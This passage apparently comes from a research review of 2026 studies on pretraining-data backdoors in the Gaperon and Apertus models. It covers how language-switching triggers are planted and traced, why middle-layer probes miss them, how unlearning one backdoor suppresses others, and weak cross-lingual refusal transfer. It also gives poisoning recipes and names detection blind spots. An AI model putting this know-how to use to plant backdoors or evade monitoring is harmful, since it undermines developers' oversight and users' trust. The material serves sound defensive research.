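The Gaperon models trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, roughly ten times as many as the largest model of Souly and colleagues, so a model can learn a backdoor even at a realistic scale of training. But the 25,600 poisoned texts are about a hundred times the 250 documents that were enough in the earlier experiment, so Gaperon doesn't show that a few hundred would work at this scale. It also provides little evidence about how long a backdoor lasts after training on poisoned texts stops, because the models probably trained on some of them shortly before the end.

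*Apertus* used much less poison and stopped adding it well before pretraining ended. The poison included 50 conversations in which a user asks a question in English, followed by a trigger, and the assistant replies in German. Each conversation appeared twice in the training data. The poison also included false facts about Pokémon, with 50 documents for each fact, to test whether these could override correct information elsewhere in the data. Both the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models then trained on at least 6 trillion more tokens without poison before post-training began.

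Apertus is therefore a harder test of whether a backdoor lasts. It would be unsurprising if the backdoor failed, since 100 documents were too few in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The smaller model may not have been trained on all 100 copies, because its training used only about 80% of the data mixture that contained them.

In both Gaperon and Apertus, the trigger follows English text and changes the language of the output. These backdoors affect people who write in English, but the models also learned them from English. An attack through a low-resource language would need poison written in, say, Lingala that changes the response to an English prompt, and neither project includes such poison. Gaperon can still show whether a backdoor uses the parts of a model that normally control its output language.

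### Comparing a trigger with ordinary French

In each layer of a Transformer, components called attention heads copy information between positions in the text, and then a small network called an MLP processes each position separately. Both add their output to a running list of numbers kept for each position. After the last layer, the list for the final position determines the next token.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that carry Gaperon's triggers. They used activation patching, which copies the output of one component from one run of a model into another run and measures the effect:

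1. They ran the model on English passages followed by the real trigger and recorded the average output of each head.
2. They ran it again with a fake trigger, made of other Latin words with the same number of tokens. The model now had no reason to switch language.
3. In this second run, they replaced the output of one head at a time with its recorded average and measured how much more probable the French or German continuation became.

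The score for a head is

Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, head replaced) − log p(y | fake trigger)

where y is the first token of the continuation. A head with a high score carries information about the real trigger.

Lasnier and colleagues then repeated the procedure without any trigger. The recorded run had a French passage before the French continuation, and the other run had an English passage there instead. High scores now identified the heads that normally lead the model to continue in French. They compared the ten highest-scoring heads from each procedure using the Jaccard index (0 for no shared heads, 1 for identical lists).

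The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three model sizes and two languages, so the lists shared three to six of their ten heads. Two random lists would give an index below 0.01. Italian and Spanish relied on many of the same heads, although neither language had a trigger, so the overlap isn't just a side effect of the poisoning. The backdoors seem to have used parts the models already had for choosing a language.

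The evidence that the models need these shared heads is mixed. Lasnier and colleagues found that, for German, switching off these heads made models of every size worse at predicting the continuation than switching off random heads did. For French, this happened only in the smallest model. They suggest that the larger models have spare routes to French because they trained on so much of it. If that is right, the overlap shows where information about the trigger travels, but blocking those heads wouldn't reliably stop the French backdoor.

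### Following the French trigger through the layers

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through all 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They also used activation patching, but measured how strongly the model preferred a set of French tokens to a set of English ones. LD is the difference between the average scores of the two sets, and the effect of a component is

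recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupt) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) × 100%

The clean run contains the trigger, and in the corrupt run, random noise replaces it. The patched run is the corrupt run with one component's output copied from the clean run. A recovery of 100% means that this component alone fully restores the preference for French.

They describe three phases. Between layers 3 and 7, about ten attention heads move information from the trigger's tokens into the last position, each accounting for at most about 3% of the effect. The information then stays in that position through the middle layers. Finally, the MLP in the last layer turns it into a preference for French words, with a recovery of about 62%.

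The middle phase matters most for detection. At each layer, Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether a text is French or English. From layers 17 to 26, the probes classified the triggered text as English, even though the model was about to write French. Corrupting the last position at any single layer almost eliminated the switch to French, so the information behind the switch was present throughout, in a form the probes couldn't detect.

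Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal is orthogonal to French, meaning that its direction in the model's internal space is unrelated to the difference between French and English. This is less certain than the result from the probes, because they found no stable direction for French in layers 16 to 29 to compare the signal with. They also trained the probes on only 30 pairs of sentences.

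Their main measurements were more robust. Random noise often made the model write gibberish, so they repeated the key tests with common English words in place of the trigger. From layer 7 onwards, the two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points. At layer 3, however, recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with common words, so the precise figures for the earliest layers depend on the method.

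### Where the two studies agree

Both studies found that the model detects the trigger in its early layers, and that the output stage handles the resulting signal much as it handles ordinary French. Both also found that attention in layer 17 plays a role, although Kulumba and colleagues could not work out what it does.

Lasnier and colleagues emphasise attention heads in the upper layers, while Kulumba and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the last MLP. The two findings are compatible because Lasnier and colleagues scored only attention heads. They also found that the most important shared head in the 8-billion-parameter model produced only moderately similar outputs for the French trigger and for ordinary French (a cosine similarity of 0.37, where 1 means the same direction). The same head can therefore help process the trigger and ordinary French without carrying the same signal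 for each.

Lasnier and colleagues propose monitoring the heads that control a known behaviour, while Kulumba and colleagues warn that searching the middle layers for French-like signals would miss this backdoor. Searching the last layer might work, but by then a developer could simply look at the French output.

Kulumba and colleagues left German out of their analysis because their measurements for it were too noisy. They attribute this to a lack of German in the training data, which they estimate at less than 1% of the tokens. But the German trigger worked 98.3% of the time in the same model, so the backdoor was planted successfully even though it was hard to analyse. The small share doesn't make German a stand-in for a low-resource language, because 1% of 4 trillion tokens is 40 billion, far more text than most languages have on the web.

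The agreement between the studies is also weaker evidence because they share authors and examine the same family of models. Lasnier and colleagues tested only languages in Latin script. Neither study looked at a backdoor that changes the content of an answer but not its language.

### Removing one backdoor to suppress others

If backdoors share parts of a model, removing a known one might disable an unknown one. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* with six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. They used eight backdoors in four pairs: switching to French or German, writing about something positive or negative, producing one of two fixed sentences, and writing in capitals or in lower case.

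Gaperon already had the two language switches from pretraining. The researchers added the others by briefly continuing each model's pretraining on data in which each backdoor appeared in 1% of the texts. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on texts in which the original English continued after the trigger. After each removal, they tested all eight triggers on 1,000 passages.

In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon, removing either language switch also removed the other. In the Llama model of the same size, removing the German switch or either letter-case backdoor suppressed the French switch, while removing one of the fixed-sentence backdoors left it almost unchanged. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of other backdoors. Further training on clean text without triggers removed none of the backdoors, just as clean fine-tuning had done little against those in BLOOM.

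To explain why some removals spread and others don't, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each attention head and MLP changed during a removal. They then compared two removals, i and j, with a distance:

CASD(i, j) = Σ_c | d_i(c) − d_j(c) |

Here d_i(c) is the average change in component c after the removal of backdoor i, and the sum runs over all components. A small distance means that both removals changed the same parts of the model by similar amounts. The smaller the distance between two backdoors' removals, the less often one backdoor still worked after the other was removed. The average rank correlation between this distance and how often the backdoor still worked was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model.

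These correlations probably overstate the relationship, because each removal contributes measurements from successive training steps and both quantities tend to fall during training. The distance also compares only the size of the changes, so it would treat two equally large changes in opposite directions as identical.

Every trigger in the main experiment consisted of three unusual words. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern. This can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed-sentence backdoors had the same kind of trigger and still survived.

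Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant and then remove their own backdoors, hoping to disable an attacker's as well. This would be attractive for low-resource languages because nobody would have to find the trigger or read the poisoned text. But the poisoned passages in the experiment began in English, so it is unclear whether removing a backdoor learned from English would disable one learned from Lingala. The fixed sentences that were hard to remove are also a concern, because an attacker may well want a model to repeat one particular claim.

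### How refusals carry over from English

Ordinary safety training can provide indirect evidence of whether poison spreads between languages. Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests mainly in English. If those refusals barely carry over to a low-resource language, the model may connect that language only loosely to English, and poison might not transfer well between them either.

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) examined refusals in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi, four African languages they class as low-resource. They collected harmful and harmless requests in English and each of these languages, and native speakers corrected the translations. They then gave the requests to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and recorded the internal activations at the last token.

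The average for harmful English requests minus the average for harmless ones gives a direction, r_en, that earlier research has linked to refusal. The same subtraction in another language L gives r_L. The share of the English signal that remains in L is

retained = (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%

The table shows how far harmful requests translated literally into L shift the model's layer 16 activations in the English refusal direction, as a percentage of the shift that harmful requests in English cause. A negative figure means a shift in the opposite direction.

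| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1 | −0.6 | −7.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama | −7.4 | −1.6 | 27.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2 | 1.0 | −1.1 | 8.6 |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10%. Native speakers also rewrote the requests to fit local culture, which changed the figures by at most slightly more than 3 percentage points, so stilted translations alone do not explain the weak signal.

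Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models understand the harmful concepts but fail to connect them to refusal. The evidence for understanding is thin because it rests on the similarity between literal and culturally adapted requests in the same language. A model that understood neither version might also represent them similarly.

The study also measured internal signals and did not test whether the models refused. It did not include a high-resource language such as French for comparison, so it can't show whether the signal is weak because these languages have little text or because it is weak outside English in general. Swahili had the strongest result in Llama and the weakest in Mistral, which suggests that the amount of text is not the only cause.

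Tests of models' answers fit the general pattern. *TukaBench* (2026) measures how models respond to harmful requests in English and several African languages. Explicit refusals were strongest in Swahili. In the languages with less text, models more often complied or gave an irrelevant or incoherent answer. Models also gave more irrelevant answers to harmless requests in African languages than in English, which suggests that they often failed to understand the request.

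### Can poison leave a weakly connected language?

If a model connects Twi only loosely to English, poison in Twi should have little effect on its English answers. This is an inference rather than a finding. Refusal training carries over from English to Twi, while poison would have to carry over from Twi to English.

The fine-tuning experiments partly support the inference because, in GPT-3.5, poison spread into Thai much more easily than out of it. If this imbalance is common, weak transfer from English into Twi would suggest even weaker transfer back. But the imbalance had almost disappeared in GPT-4o. Oppong and colleagues also tested models much smaller than today's leading systems, so the loose connection between English and Twi may be specific to small models and may not protect users of larger ones. The inference also applies mainly to poison that must cross between languages by its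 meaning, not to triggers spelled the same in both.

Refusals may also be a poor guide to how false facts carry over between languages. Developers train refusals late and in few languages, whereas a model learns facts from all its pretraining text. Apertus offers an easy way to study this because its weights and poisoned documents are public. Anyone can prompt it about the false Pokémon facts in different languages and compare the answers with the amount of training text in each. If it repeated a false fact in German but not in Swahili, that would help show how far a planted claim carries over. Gaperon's developers also added 130 sets of invented facts, but the Gaperon models cover far fewer languages.

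Testing the direction that matters would require new poisoned texts, but not a new model trained from scratch. Bouger and colleagues planted each backdoor using about 210 million tokens of further training and roughly 500 poisoned texts. Researchers could apply the same procedure to Apertus and run the Swahili test suggested for instruction tuning at the pretraining stage instead. Activation patching could then show whether the Swahili and English triggers use the same attention heads, which would help to distinguish a backdoor that transfers between languages through meaning from one that depends on spelling.
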